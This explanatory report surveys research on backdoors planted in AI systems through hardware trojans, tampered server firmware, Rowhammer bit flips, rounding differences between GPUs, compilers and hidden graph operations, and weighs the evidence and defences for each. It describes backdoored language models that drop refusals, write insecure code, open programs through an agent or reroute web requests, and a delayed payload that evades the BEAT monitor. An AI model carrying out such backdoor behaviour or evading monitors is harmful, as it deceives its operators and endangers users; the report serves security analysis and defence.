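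The attack excludes general-purpose GPUs, but the researchers suggest how it might work on an accelerator that runs many models. The attacker would place trojans in a few of the chip's computing units, and the compiler would send the altered neuron's work to one of them. The researchers expect this to take little effort, but they report no experiment. The attacker would also have to control the compiler as well as the chip, which may not be a great obstacle when the chip's maker supplies both.

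Because a circuit detects the trigger, the attacker can easily add further conditions. In a small experiment, the researchers used two stickers in different corners of the picture. The attack succeeded every time both stickers were present, but neither had any effect alone. The paper also describes a trojan that activates only after several triggers appear in a particular order, and one with a counter that activates it after a set time or a certain number of answers. Its example is a car that begins to fail after a certain mileage, so that the failure looks like wear. The paper presents all of these as demonstrations but gives results only for the pair of stickers. A counter would very likely work, since it is such a common circuit. It is unknown how much it would add to the trojan's size and how easily an inspector could find it.

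### Chips that run language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a backdoored chip only has to raise one label's score. But a language model has to write text that fits the question, and a tiny circuit cannot store suitable answers to every question. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026), by part of the HAMLOCK team, describes a solution. The attacker stores the unwanted behaviour in the model's weights but makes it depend on a key. The key is a set of unusual values for a few of the model's internal numbers, which ordinary text is very unlikely to produce. When the chip detects the trigger, it writes the key into the calculation once, and the model then produces the rest of the harmful answer without further help.

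The researchers tested three payloads, which made the model refuse harmless requests, express dislike of whatever topic the user raised, or comply with dangerous requests that it would normally refuse. Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, refused 9 per cent of triggered harmless requests without the tampered chip and 99.7 per cent with it. The chip raised the model's compliance with triggered dangerous requests from zero to 82 per cent. Across the five models they tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the attack success rate ranged from 69 to almost 100 per cent.

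The trigger can also be a word that the model writes itself. For example, it might be the name of an AI assistant. If a user asks for a good assistant and the model starts to recommend that one, the payload starts in the middle of the answer, although the request contained nothing suspicious. This worked more than 99 per cent of the time on both models tested. But on one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, the tampered chip also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused from 10.4 to 17.4 per cent. An operator who ran the same requests on two different types of chip might well notice the difference.

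A short delay can also defeat a monitor. BEAT, a detector for models that have been made to answer dangerous requests, compares a model's answers with its usual refusals. It caught at least 93 per cent of triggered requests when the payload began at the first word. When the model began with an ordinary refusal and the payload started after 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the detection rate fell to between 5 and 12 per cent, at a setting where BEAT also raises false alarms on 5 per cent of clean requests.

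The evidence from hardware is more limited. The researchers added their circuits to an FPGA design that runs a toy model with 260,000 parameters. This added four look-up tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA, to the roughly 233,000 already in the design. They note that the design software's results vary slightly between runs, so a difference of four shows little more than that the trojan is very small. The models in the main experiments are thousands of times larger than the toy model, so the success rates for those models must come from software that imitates the tampered chip.

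The team also simulated the circuit with up to 100,000 random inputs, and the payload never started. This is a weak test, because random inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger. The attacker is again a supplier who builds a custom accelerator for a known model. None of the experiments used the general-purpose data-centre accelerators that run the most capable language models.

### Trojans that make a model less accurate

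Some hardware trojans are meant only to make a model perform worse, and in some designs the attacker does not need to know the model. The simplest versions cause damage that any user would notice once it started. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), researchers ran a network that exchanges short pulses instead of ordinary numbers on an FPGA. After a particular input activated the trojan, one neuron fired constantly, and the network's accuracy at recognising the four suits of playing cards fell from 85 to 25 per cent, no better than random guessing. The trojan increased the chip's estimated power consumption by only a thousandth of a watt.

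In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) inserted a trojan by altering FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA design. Their version left the weights alone and added a counter and a payload to the circuits of the last layer. They tested six variants on a real board. In the mildest case, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. In the worst, the chip gave the same label for every picture from the fifth onwards, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93 to 10 per cent.

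FINN's check missed the trojan because it tests one input and then resets the circuit, so the counter never reached five. A buyer who ran ten pictures in a row would have seen the worst variant. Ahmed and colleagues chose the low number to make the experiment easy to repeat, but a real attacker could choose a much higher one. Their trojan was also fairly large, increasing the number of one type of circuit element by up to 7.5 per cent. An owner could discover this by building the same network with a clean copy of the compiler.

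Gradual damage would be harder to recognise as an attack. The engineering association IEEE describes research that ranks a model's weights by how much a small change in each one increases the model's errors. The researchers designed six trojans that alter the most sensitive weights, aiming for a gradual decline, and tested them in a small network on an FPGA. The same ranking would help a designer decide which weights to protect first.

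*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes an attack that adds no circuitry. A dishonest factory or design supplier swaps the input wires of some adders inside the chip's multipliers. Every sum is still correct, because A + B equals B + A. But some transistors wear out faster the longer their input is zero, and the swap increases this wear in transistors that the circuit's speed depends on. Over the years, these transistors slow down until the multiplier cannot finish in time and begins to return wrong results.

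In simulations of four years of use, average accuracy fell by 51 per cent for networks that analyse images and by 14 per cent for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The chip would pass its tests on delivery because it works correctly at that point and has no trigger to discover. The method could also affect ordinary processors and GPUs. The attacker cannot set a date for the failure, because wear depends on temperature, voltage and workload. Nobody has yet aged a real chip in this way. An operator who regularly repeated a calculation with a known answer would probably notice the errors as they appeared.

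### Published defences

Most of the proposed defences are still ideas. Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same quantised model in ordinary software and comparing many of its answers with the chip's. This could work quite well against their own attack, because once someone has loaded replacement weights into the trojan, the chip uses them in every calculation. Its exact scores should therefore differ slightly even on ordinary pictures it labels correctly. But the owner will find nothing by making the comparison on delivery, when the trojan is still empty.

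Comparing a chip's scores with those from an untampered chip is less useful against HAMLOCK, because the altered model gives the same scores on both until the trigger appears. An owner who still has the original model could compare the chip's scores with that model's instead. Quantisation also changes the scores, so the owner would need to know exactly how the supplier rounded the weights before treating a difference as suspicious.

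Warnecke and colleagues also propose shuffling the order in which weights travel to the accelerator, so that the trojan could not find the ones it is meant to replace. This would stop the attack but would not reveal that the chip contains a trojan. Clements and Lao suggest training networks to tolerate small disturbances. An attacker would then have to alter more neurons, which would make the trojan easier to detect. They had not tested the idea when they published it.

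Amgain and colleagues call for tools that check the model and the chip together, for instance by comparing the path that data should take through the compiled model with the circuits in the chip's layout. They leave building these tools to others. An owner would also need access to the layout, which a dishonest supplier has strong reason to withhold.

Until such tools exist, an owner can make the HAMLOCK attack harder by withholding the model's weights from the chip's supplier. A supplier that never handles the model cannot add the signal that activates the trojan, unless it works with whoever provided the model. With this precaution, the owner cannot use a chip that has the network built in. It also would not prevent the ageing attack, which requires no change to the model.

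## How can tampered firmware change what a model does?

Tampered firmware can change a model's answers by altering the weights after the server has loaded them into memory. The file on disk stays intact, as in the Xilinx attack, but unlike that attack, this method doesn't need a hidden circuit.

Owners usually check the model file before the server copies the weights into memory, where they stay while the model answers questions. This leaves what Eclypsium, an American security firm, calls an "integrity gap". International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the firm's warning that a component with sufficient privileges can change the loaded weights after the normal checks.

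Firmware often has that privilege. It runs first, so it can alter the operating system as it loads. It configures the hardware that controls which devices may write to which parts of memory, and it runs the devices themselves. It often installs its own updates, so a malicious version could block its replacement.

### What each part can reach

On most servers, the host's firmware follows a standard called UEFI. The firmware prepares the main processor and memory, then loads the operating system. A tampered version could change the operating system before any security software starts, and so gain access to the driver and the model's weights. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the host as the easiest target.

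Secure Boot limits what can load after the firmware, but it depends on the firmware working properly. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that AI models had found a way to bypass Secure Boot, and that updates were still rolling out. Confidential computing is a stronger limit. In the design NVIDIA describes, the processor and GPU keep the model in protected areas that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. The owner has to buy hardware that supports this and switch it on.

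The BMC can reach the model through the host. NVIDIA's researchers had no source code for the BMC firmware they examined, so they reverse-engineered a device's firmware image. The 18 vulnerabilities they found ranged from poor password handling to memory errors, and one memory error let an attacker run code without logging in. The firmware also lacked several protections standard in modern software. With control of the BMC, the researchers could use its remote keyboard and screen to change how the host started, and write directly to the flash chip that holds the host's start-up settings.

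Some ordinary precautions would have made this harder. The host's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot was off when the researchers first got in. A UEFI settings password would have blocked the simplest way of disabling Secure Boot, but it could still have been disabled through the flash chip.

NVIDIA sent its findings to American Megatrends for patching, but does not confirm in its account that all 18 flaws are fixed, and servers stay vulnerable until someone installs the patches. The researchers also found that the firmware still leaked a scrambled form of its passwords, a problem first identified in 2013. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security firm runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. The firm's scans also found 86,000 BMCs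 exposed to the internet.

Many AI servers have a network card with its own processor and software, called a data processing unit (DPU). NVIDIA explains that cloud companies run their control software on this processor, which helps them keep customers out of each other's resources. It also means security software on the host may not detect what the card is doing. Network cards read and write main memory directly to save time, and in large clusters they often write to GPU memory as well.

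The main limit on a DPU is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts each device to certain areas of memory. It helps only if it is switched on, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) includes a report that the default start-up settings leave it off.

An NVIDIA GPU also has firmware, which runs on small processors that start the chip, manage its work and move data in and out. This firmware could in principle change a model's weights even under confidential computing, because the GPU has to decrypt the weights before using them. The main obstacle is that the chip checks the firmware for NVIDIA's signature, which probably makes GPU firmware the hardest of the four for an outsider to alter. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated GPU firmware changing a model's answers.

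### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 Eclypsium showed how an attacker who controls a device in the server could change a model's answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, explains that the attacker needs access to the data processing unit (DPU) or the baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain protections must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The model ran on an NVIDIA computing platform, but news reports do not name it.

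The researchers altered the model's weights remotely. In one test, this raised the model's estimated probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). The attack can take less than a minute, and users notice nothing.

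No check of the model file would detect the compromise, and according to Eclypsium, "traditional security controls" did not detect it either. This is plausible for software that monitors only the host's operating system, since the DPU can write to memory without going through the operating system. But the phrase is too broad to establish which security products would have failed.

The demonstration is good evidence that an attacker with this access can make a loaded model give particular bad answers. Some of Eclypsium's other claims are predictions. Geller quotes its warning that a subtle change "could" lead a coding model to weaken security checks or choose unsafe components. Eclypsium also expects the attack to work on other makers' hardware, which is reasonable because devices in other servers write to memory in the same way, but the demonstration used only NVIDIA's platform. News reports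 give no figures for how the altered model performed on other questions, although an owner's chance of noticing the tampering depends heavily on that performance.

The link to supply-chain tampering is also an inference. In the demonstration the attacker gained access to a working server, whereas a dishonest supplier could deliver a DPU that already contained the malicious code.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells firmware monitoring for AI servers, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. NVIDIA's spokesperson said that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. This is compatible with Eclypsium's account, in which the attack works only when protections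 are off. The practical risk therefore depends on how many data centres leave them off, and neither company seems to have published a figure.

A separate laboratory test suggests that choosing which weights to change is not a great obstacle. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, used a malicious software module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. They used rank-one model editing, a method that researchers developed for changing single facts in a language model. It replaces one table of weights, W, with

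W′ = W + uv<sup>T</sup>

where u and v are two lists of numbers. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights, but the two lists together contain only 2,000 numbers, so the payload takes up little space. Their company, Stealthium, also sells a product that detects such attacks. The test involved no firmware, but firmware that can write to the same memory could make the same change.

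### One flipped bit

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent.

The way computers store numbers explains how this is possible. In a common 16-bit format, the size of a typical weight is

2<sup>e − 15</sup> × (1 + m/1024)

where five bits store e and ten bits store m. The first of the five bits is worth 16. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. A number of that size can swamp the rest of the sum it belongs to, and later layers then work with the wrong result.

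Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The attacker ran an ordinary program and took turns on the GPU with the victim. *GPUHammer* explains that some of NVIDIA's server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory instead. The result may not apply to the largest models, which mostly run on these GPUs.

The attack also relied on error-correcting code (ECC) being off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so that errors can be found. According to CyberInsider, the version on NVIDIA's workstation cards corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA advised owners to switch ECC on. Lin and colleagues found that ECC could slow models on the A6000 by up to 10 per cent, which gives some owners a reason to leave it off.

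Work in 2026 made the threat more serious. In the spring, researchers presented two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that flip bits in a GPU's memory to take control of the whole machine. Both require the IOMMU to be off, but a third attack, announced in April, works with it on. GPUThor followed in August. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to defeat ECC on NVIDIA GPUs. On four workstation cards, all with GDDR6 memory, it gave an ordinary program full control of the host while ECC was on. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, written for the security company Kaspersky, more cautiously calls the attack "partially effective".

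None of these attacks requires a tampered part. But ECC and the IOMMU can be turned on or off, and host firmware normally controls at least the IOMMU setting. A supplier could ship firmware that leaves the IOMMU off, which would help an accomplice who later got a program onto the machine. An inspector might well mistake that setting for an ordinary default.

Firmware that can write to memory does not need Rowhammer, and ECC would not stop it. ECC detects data that changed by accident or interference. When a device writes a new value through the normal channel, the memory system calculates new check bits to match, so ECC detects no error.

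### Random and targeted changes

Random damage that has a significant effect, as in the GPUHammer experiment, tends to change many different answers, so a short test with known answers has a good chance of detecting it. A targeted change leaves most answers unchanged, so the same test is more likely to miss it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, tested such changes on shopping assistants built from language models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. If q is the user's request, θ the original weights and θ′ the weights after the flips, the attacker wants

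f<sub>θ′</sub>(q) = T(q) if q contains the trigger, and f<sub>θ</sub>(q) if it does not

where T(q) is the answer that the attacker prefers. In the researchers' example, someone who asks for "sneakers" gets a recommendation for one particular brand, while other requests produce the usual results. Across six models, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99 per cent. Accuracy on requests without the trigger stayed between 90 and 100 per cent.

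The paper also describes a change that leaves the final recommendation correct but makes the assistant use a different online shop to find it. Someone who checked only the recommendations would miss the change.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole model and can flip any bit. This overstates what Rowhammer can do, because it can flip only bits in vulnerable memory cells. The assumption is more realistic for tampered firmware with access to memory, which can read the weights and overwrite them with any values.

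### Why malicious firmware is hard to remove

Reloading clean weights removes a change made only to the copy in memory, but malicious firmware could make the same change again after every restart. Firmware is usually stored in flash memory on the circuit board, so it remains after someone replaces the disk, reinstalls the operating system or downloads the model again.

Cleaning one device may not be enough either. NVIDIA's researchers were able to write to the host's flash chip from the BMC, so a malicious BMC could in principle restore bad settings or code after a technician had repaired the host. An ordinary update may also fail, because the tampered firmware that receives it could discard the new version and report success. A technician can avoid this by reprogramming the flash chip with separate equipment, but doing this for thousands of servers in a data centre takes far longer than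 updating them remotely.

The problem also affects companies that rent out whole servers, because one customer could leave altered firmware behind for the next. In an article about its products, Eclypsium warns that attackers could use BMC flaws to put a persistent backdoor into NVIDIA's DGX servers and control every model that runs on them. The firm infers this from the flaws and does not report any such attack.

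### Suppliers and intruders

A firmware supplier can insert its own code before delivery and choose the default settings, whereas an outside intruder needs a flaw or a stolen password to get into a device and depends on the owner having left protections off. If the supplier also holds the signing key, the device will accept the altered firmware as genuine. Installing updates promptly protects well against intruders but may not help here, because the updates come from the same supplier.

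The signature connects the malicious code to the supplier's key, so any customer who keeps a copy of the firmware has evidence that the supplier, or someone who stole its key, approved it. A careful supplier might therefore prefer to plant a flaw that looks accidental, although an outside researcher might find it first and put the supplier under pressure to fix it.

A signing key normally covers only one firm's products, so a dishonest BMC supplier could not sign firmware for an NVIDIA GPU. It might not need to if it could reach the model's weights through the host. Confidential computing can block that access and can also keep a malicious network card from reaching the model. It protects much less against the GPU's own maker, whose firmware handles the decrypted weights and helps produce the attestation that the owner relies on.

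## Can one model file behave differently on different machines?

Two machines can load the same file, run untampered software and still give different answers. A malicious supplier of the weights can exploit this alone, by preparing the file so that only one of those answers is harmful. Unlike firmware tampering, this attack changes nothing on the server. The file has the expected hash, the copy in memory matches it, and every chip works as its maker intended.

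### Why the same sum can have two answers

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which the calculator rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. If the calculator adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

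A neural network adds up long lists of products for every neuron. An accelerator splits each sum among many small computing units and then combines their partial results. These units differ between chips, so the software written for each chip groups the numbers differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100-by-100 table with the number 0.01 and had two NVIDIA GPUs add up the squares of all the entries. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and its successor, the H100, returned 0.99999905.

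Such differences rarely matter. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared three ordinary image classifiers before and after compiling them, which also changes the order of the arithmetic. The scores differed by less than a millionth, and the labels were the same for every picture tested. The highest-scoring label normally leads by far more than a rounding error.

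### A backdoor that depends on the GPU

Möller and colleagues showed how an attacker can shrink that lead for a chosen picture. In their scenario, a company tests a downloaded model on one type of GPU and uses another type in production. The attacker wants the model to mislabel the picture in production only. Let g be the score of the correct label minus the score of the best wrong label. If h<sub>1</sub> is the test GPU and h<sub>2</sub> the production GPU, the attacker needs

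g(h<sub>1</sub>) > 0 > g(h<sub>2</sub>)

The attacker first adjusts the weights until g is almost zero for the chosen picture, while other pictures keep their usual labels. Rounding then determines which label the chosen picture gets. The two GPUs may still produce the same label, so the attacker makes many slightly different versions of the model, each with different rounding errors, and keeps one for which the GPUs produce different labels.

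The researchers tried the attack on five NVIDIA GPU configurations: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 in a mode that divides the chip among several users. For each pair of configurations and each of three image models, they ran it 100 times, each time with a new picture and a fresh copy of the model. The success rate in this experiment is the share of runs that produced a working backdoor.

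| Image model | Success on pairs of GPUs (average for each GPU) | Success when only one GPU should give the wrong label | Backdoors still working at reduced precision | Backdoors still working after one step of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 94–98% | 64–93% | about 25% | 6% |
| ResNet-18 | 100%, except for one pair at 0% | 90–99% | about 10% | 0.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100% | 94–99% | about 20% | 0% |

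The exception was ResNet-18 on the pair made up of an ordinary A100 and a divided one. Both gave results that were identical to the last bit, so the attack had no difference to use. The attack did work on this pair with the other two models. A buyer therefore cannot assume that two machines with the same GPU will round in the same way.

The altered models kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance, so an accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal them. But each backdoor worked for only one picture. When the researchers tried to plant several backdoors in one model, the success rate fell as they added target pictures. It stayed above 50 per cent for up to four pictures, and the attack was ineffective for larger sets.

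The picture must also be almost exactly the one the attacker prepared. The backdoors tolerated changes of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps the number format can represent, but larger changes soon broke them. That limit is much less than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital photograph, so a car's camera would almost certainly never capture the right picture of a stop sign. The attack better suits someone who can submit an exact file, for instance to a system that screens uploads. An investigator who later ran the same file on the company's development machine would get the correct label and might conclude that the model was fine.

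Adding noise to every picture can therefore work as a defence, provided the model can tolerate the noise. Changing the batch size, the number of inputs an accelerator processes together, stopped some backdoors completely but left others almost untouched. Running the model at reduced precision stopped most of the backdoors.

Retraining on a little clean data worked best, and after three steps fewer than 1 per cent of the backdoors remained. But the retrained file no longer matches the publisher's hash, and the owner has to test the model again.

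### Language models that recognise the machine

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, built a backdoor into language models that needs no particular input. They left the model's first layers unchanged, because these produce the small rounding differences between machines that the attack relies on. They adjusted the next layers to magnify those differences, so that by the time the model begins its reply, its internal numbers contain a clear signal of which type of machine it is running on. They then trained the remaining layers to produce different text depending on that signal.

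The attacker needs to know which model the victim will use, and must have access to a machine of the victim's type and at least one other type for comparison. Anyone can rent most of the machines in the experiments, which included NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPU accelerators, and processors that Amazon and Alibaba designed for their own data centres. An attacker could target Amazon's cloud customers with a backdoor that activates only on Amazon's processor, and the same model would be harmless on other machines.

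In the first test, the model began each reply with an invisible character that identified the machine. The character was correct between 92 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on which machines the researchers compared. Accuracy was lowest when they compared two closely related GPUs, the H100 and H200. Scores on two standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point on average.

The second test used a more harmful payload. Loose and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, to write insecure code when run on an A100 and safe code when run on an H200. An automatic checker found vulnerabilities in 49.0 per cent of its answers on the A100 and 15.7 per cent on the H200. The tasks were difficult, and the model had produced vulnerable code 11.8 per cent of the time before the researchers added the payload. An auditor using an H200 would therefore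 see an increase of about four percentage points, little more than the variation between repeated runs.

The paper's summary describes this attack as reliable, which is too strong because the payload appeared in about half of the answers. Still, a programmer who used the model every day would soon accumulate vulnerable code.

Three simple changes each almost completely disabled the invisible marker. One was to run the model in a more precise 32-bit format, which also makes it considerably slower. The other two deleted the least important tenth of the model's weights, each using a different method to choose them. With each change, the share of prompts on which both machines produced the right marker fell below 1 per cent, and the benchmark scores hardly changed. The researchers tested the changes on the marker but not on the insecure code.

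These defences may not stop an attacker who expects them. Möller and colleagues built backdoors specifically for the 32-bit format and succeeded in at least 94 per cent of runs on average, so higher precision does not remove the underlying weakness. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might adapt, but leave that question to later work. They also fixed the batch size at one, whereas a busy server groups requests from many users into batches of varying size. This changes the order of the arithmetic and could blur the signal.

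### The same greeting on a Mac and a server

A language model that controls other software can trigger an action on one machine and not on another. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security firm CertiK, describes a demonstration with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, connected to an altered open-weight model. When researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" with the model running on a Mac, Codex opened the Calculator program. When they sent the same greeting to the model on a server with an A100, they got only a polite reply. The weight files on the two machines had matching hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check the device's name.

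The cause was how the machines handled extremely small numbers, not the order of additions. Many AI models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose smallest normal positive value is 2<sup>−126</sup>. The format can also store some smaller values, called subnormal numbers, but some combinations of hardware and software don't preserve them. CertiK doubled 4,096 values, each either 2<sup>−130</sup> or −2<sup>−130</sup>. The A100 returned the correct result every time, 2<sup>−129</sup> with the right sign, while the Mac always returned zero.

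The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains how this can change an answer. The researchers trained part of the model to act as a gate that produces a very small number. On the A100, the number stays nonzero, and later calculations can enlarge it until it affects the reply. On the Mac, it becomes zero, so multiplying it by a large weight still gives zero.

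The harmful behaviour can appear on either machine. Antipov (2026) reports a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-14B in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*. The unaltered model refused all 20 of the researchers' test requests on both machines. The altered model behaved as before on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained a standard refusal. Of 18 further requests, it appeared to refuse 17 on the Mac and none on the A100. The automatic check looked only for typical refusal phrases, so some of the answers not counted as refusals may have been useless or incomplete.

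The agent demonstration used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the difference persisted in two other programs for running models. Opening a calculator is harmless, but an agent with wider permissions could delete files or send them to someone else. In both runs, Codex already had permission to run a command on the computer. An owner can therefore limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, even without knowing whether the model has been tampered with.

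This trigger is probably more reliable than one that depends on the order of additions, because the Mac lost every one of these subnormal numbers. It could not distinguish between two machines that treat subnormal numbers alike, such as a laboratory's development server and an identical production server.

### When compilation is the trigger

The two machines can also be a single machine before and after compilation. To make a model run faster, a compiler merges operations that the original file lists separately. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small model that calculates

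((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The compiler replaces this with 0.1x + 0.2, which is equal in exact arithmetic but takes fewer steps and so rounds differently. Inserting a trojan in FINN-Tro required altering the compiler, but here the official compiler does its normal job.

Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a small pattern in a corner of the picture. Some numbers inside a network have an effect only if they exceed a threshold, and the pattern moves a few of them very close to it. In the original file, they stay just below the threshold, so the pattern has no effect. Compilation changes the rounding, which moves them just above the threshold, and the network outputs the attacker's label.

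The researchers tested six models, three widely used compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), and two platforms, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious, and the trigger worked no more often than guessing would. After compilation, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time. On pictures without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models always gave the same label. The attack also carried over to compilers other than the one the attacker had prepared for, so the attacker does not need to know every detail of the victim's system.

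Analysts could run the detectors on the compiled model, since that is the version that will run. This can be harder than inspecting the original, because compilation often removes information and functions that analysts rely on, such as the ability to calculate how a small change in an input affects the answer.

The same paper also reports results for the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. In 31 of them, the researchers found "natural triggers", input patterns that change the model's answer only after compilation, by searching for inputs on which the top two scores were nearly tied. This shows that ordinary models have weaknesses that someone could look for, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in those 31 models.

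*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to four language models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. One task asked the model to choose a tool for freeing disk space, and the attack aimed to make it pick one that formats the entire hard drive instead of a clean-up program. Across four tasks and four models, the attack success rate after compilation averaged 90 per cent and ranged from 70 to 100. Before compilation, the models answered 93 per cent of triggered inputs correctly.

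The attack worked less well when the researchers switched to a different method of speeding up the model. They report an average success rate of about 74 per cent with this method, but their detailed results average 61 per cent. For one model, a separate set of results gives 34 per cent. These conflicting figures make it hard to judge how well the attack would work if the attacker didn't know the victim's settings.

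Somebody who can only type a request may also be unable to deliver the trigger, because the researchers fed it in as numbers after the stage at which the model converts words into numbers. Wang and colleagues describe another version that needs no trigger but has to be prepared separately for each target input, much like the GPU attack on single pictures.

### Hidden logic in the model file

Some model files store a computational graph as well as weights. The graph lists the operations to perform, in order. ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems, works this way. Someone who can edit the file can add operations to the graph without changing the original weights, including an operation that does different things depending on whether a condition holds.

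*ShadowLogic* describes such a backdoor in language models. When a prompt begins with a secret phrase, the added operations change the model's internal numbers to remove its safeguards against harmful content. The backdoor does not depend on rounding, so in principle the file behaves the same way on every machine that follows its graph. A scan that checks only the weights would still miss it.

The security company HiddenLayer extended this to agents. *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes its demonstration, which used an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Hidden operations in the model detected when it was about to write a web address in an instruction to another program, then inserted the address of a server the attacker controlled. That server recorded the request, passed it on to the real website and returned the page, so the user received the expected answer. The trigger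 was a normal part of the agent's work, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. The article shows the attack working but gives no success rate.

Divyanshu reports that such backdoors survive retraining and conversion to other file formats. This is plausible, since ordinary retraining adjusts the weights and leaves the list of operations unchanged. Retraining may therefore do nothing against ShadowLogic, but a defender can find the extra operations by inspecting the model's graph. HiddenLayer sells a scanner that looks for them and says that it detects this attack. In the rounding attacks, by contrast, a few steps of retraining removed nearly all of Möller and colleagues' backdoors, but inspecting the graph would have revealed nothing unusual.

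A hash check may not reveal the added operations, because buyers often download a version that a third party has converted for a particular type of machine, and even an untampered conversion has a different hash from the developer's original file.

### What a test on one machine covers

All of these are laboratory demonstrations, and most used small models, but they undermine a common way of approving software, in which a team tests a model on a development machine and then copies the same file to production. Approval on that machine does not automatically cover the file on another GPU, in another number format or in a compiled version. According to Antipov, CertiK advises buyers to test a model in the environment where it will run, and to repeat the tests after any change to the hardware, the driver or the program that runs the model.

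Following this advice would expose some attacks more easily than others. The FloatDoor model wrote vulnerable code in almost half of its answers on the A100, so a routine security test on an A100 would very likely raise suspicion. The same is true of the Weight2Shell model that stopped refusing requests. A backdoor for one picture would remain hidden even on the production machine, unless the tester happened to use that picture. The compiled image classifiers would also pass a test without the trigger.

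Testing a model on the hardware that will run it is harder for some buyers than for others. A company with its own servers can record the GPU, driver, compiler, number format and batch size it approved, and refuse to run the model in any other configuration. A customer who rents computing power may not know which type of GPU will handle the next request. The maker of a phone app has to support hundreds of devices and cannot realistically repeat a full safety evaluation on each.

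A hardware upgrade could also activate a dormant backdoor long after delivery, without any clock or counter in the file. For example, an owner might approve a model on A100s and later trigger the backdoor by moving the model to H100s. The attacker would have needed access to an H100 when preparing the model, so this method cannot easily target a chip that does not exist yet, but it could target one already on sale that the owner is likely to buy next.

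## How does a component delay its change of behaviour?

A component with the same stored values and the same input will behave the same way next year as it does today, apart from chance and wear. An attacker who wants a delay therefore needs information that changes over time and affects what the component does, which engineers call state. For example, moving a model to new GPUs can activate a backdoor because the move changes something outside the model file.

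### A model has no clock

The weights of a language model normally stay fixed once training ends. In simplified form, its answer is

y = f(x, r; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, x for all the text the model receives, and r for the random numbers that the software uses to choose between likely words. Nothing in the formula records the time or the number of questions answered so far. The model does build up temporary results as it reads and writes, but according to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), the software typically discards them when the calculation ends.

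Chance alone can produce a crude delay. If a model misbehaves at random in one answer out of 10,000, the first bad answer will come after about 10,000 answers on average. But it could come on the first day of testing, and the attacker cannot control the date.

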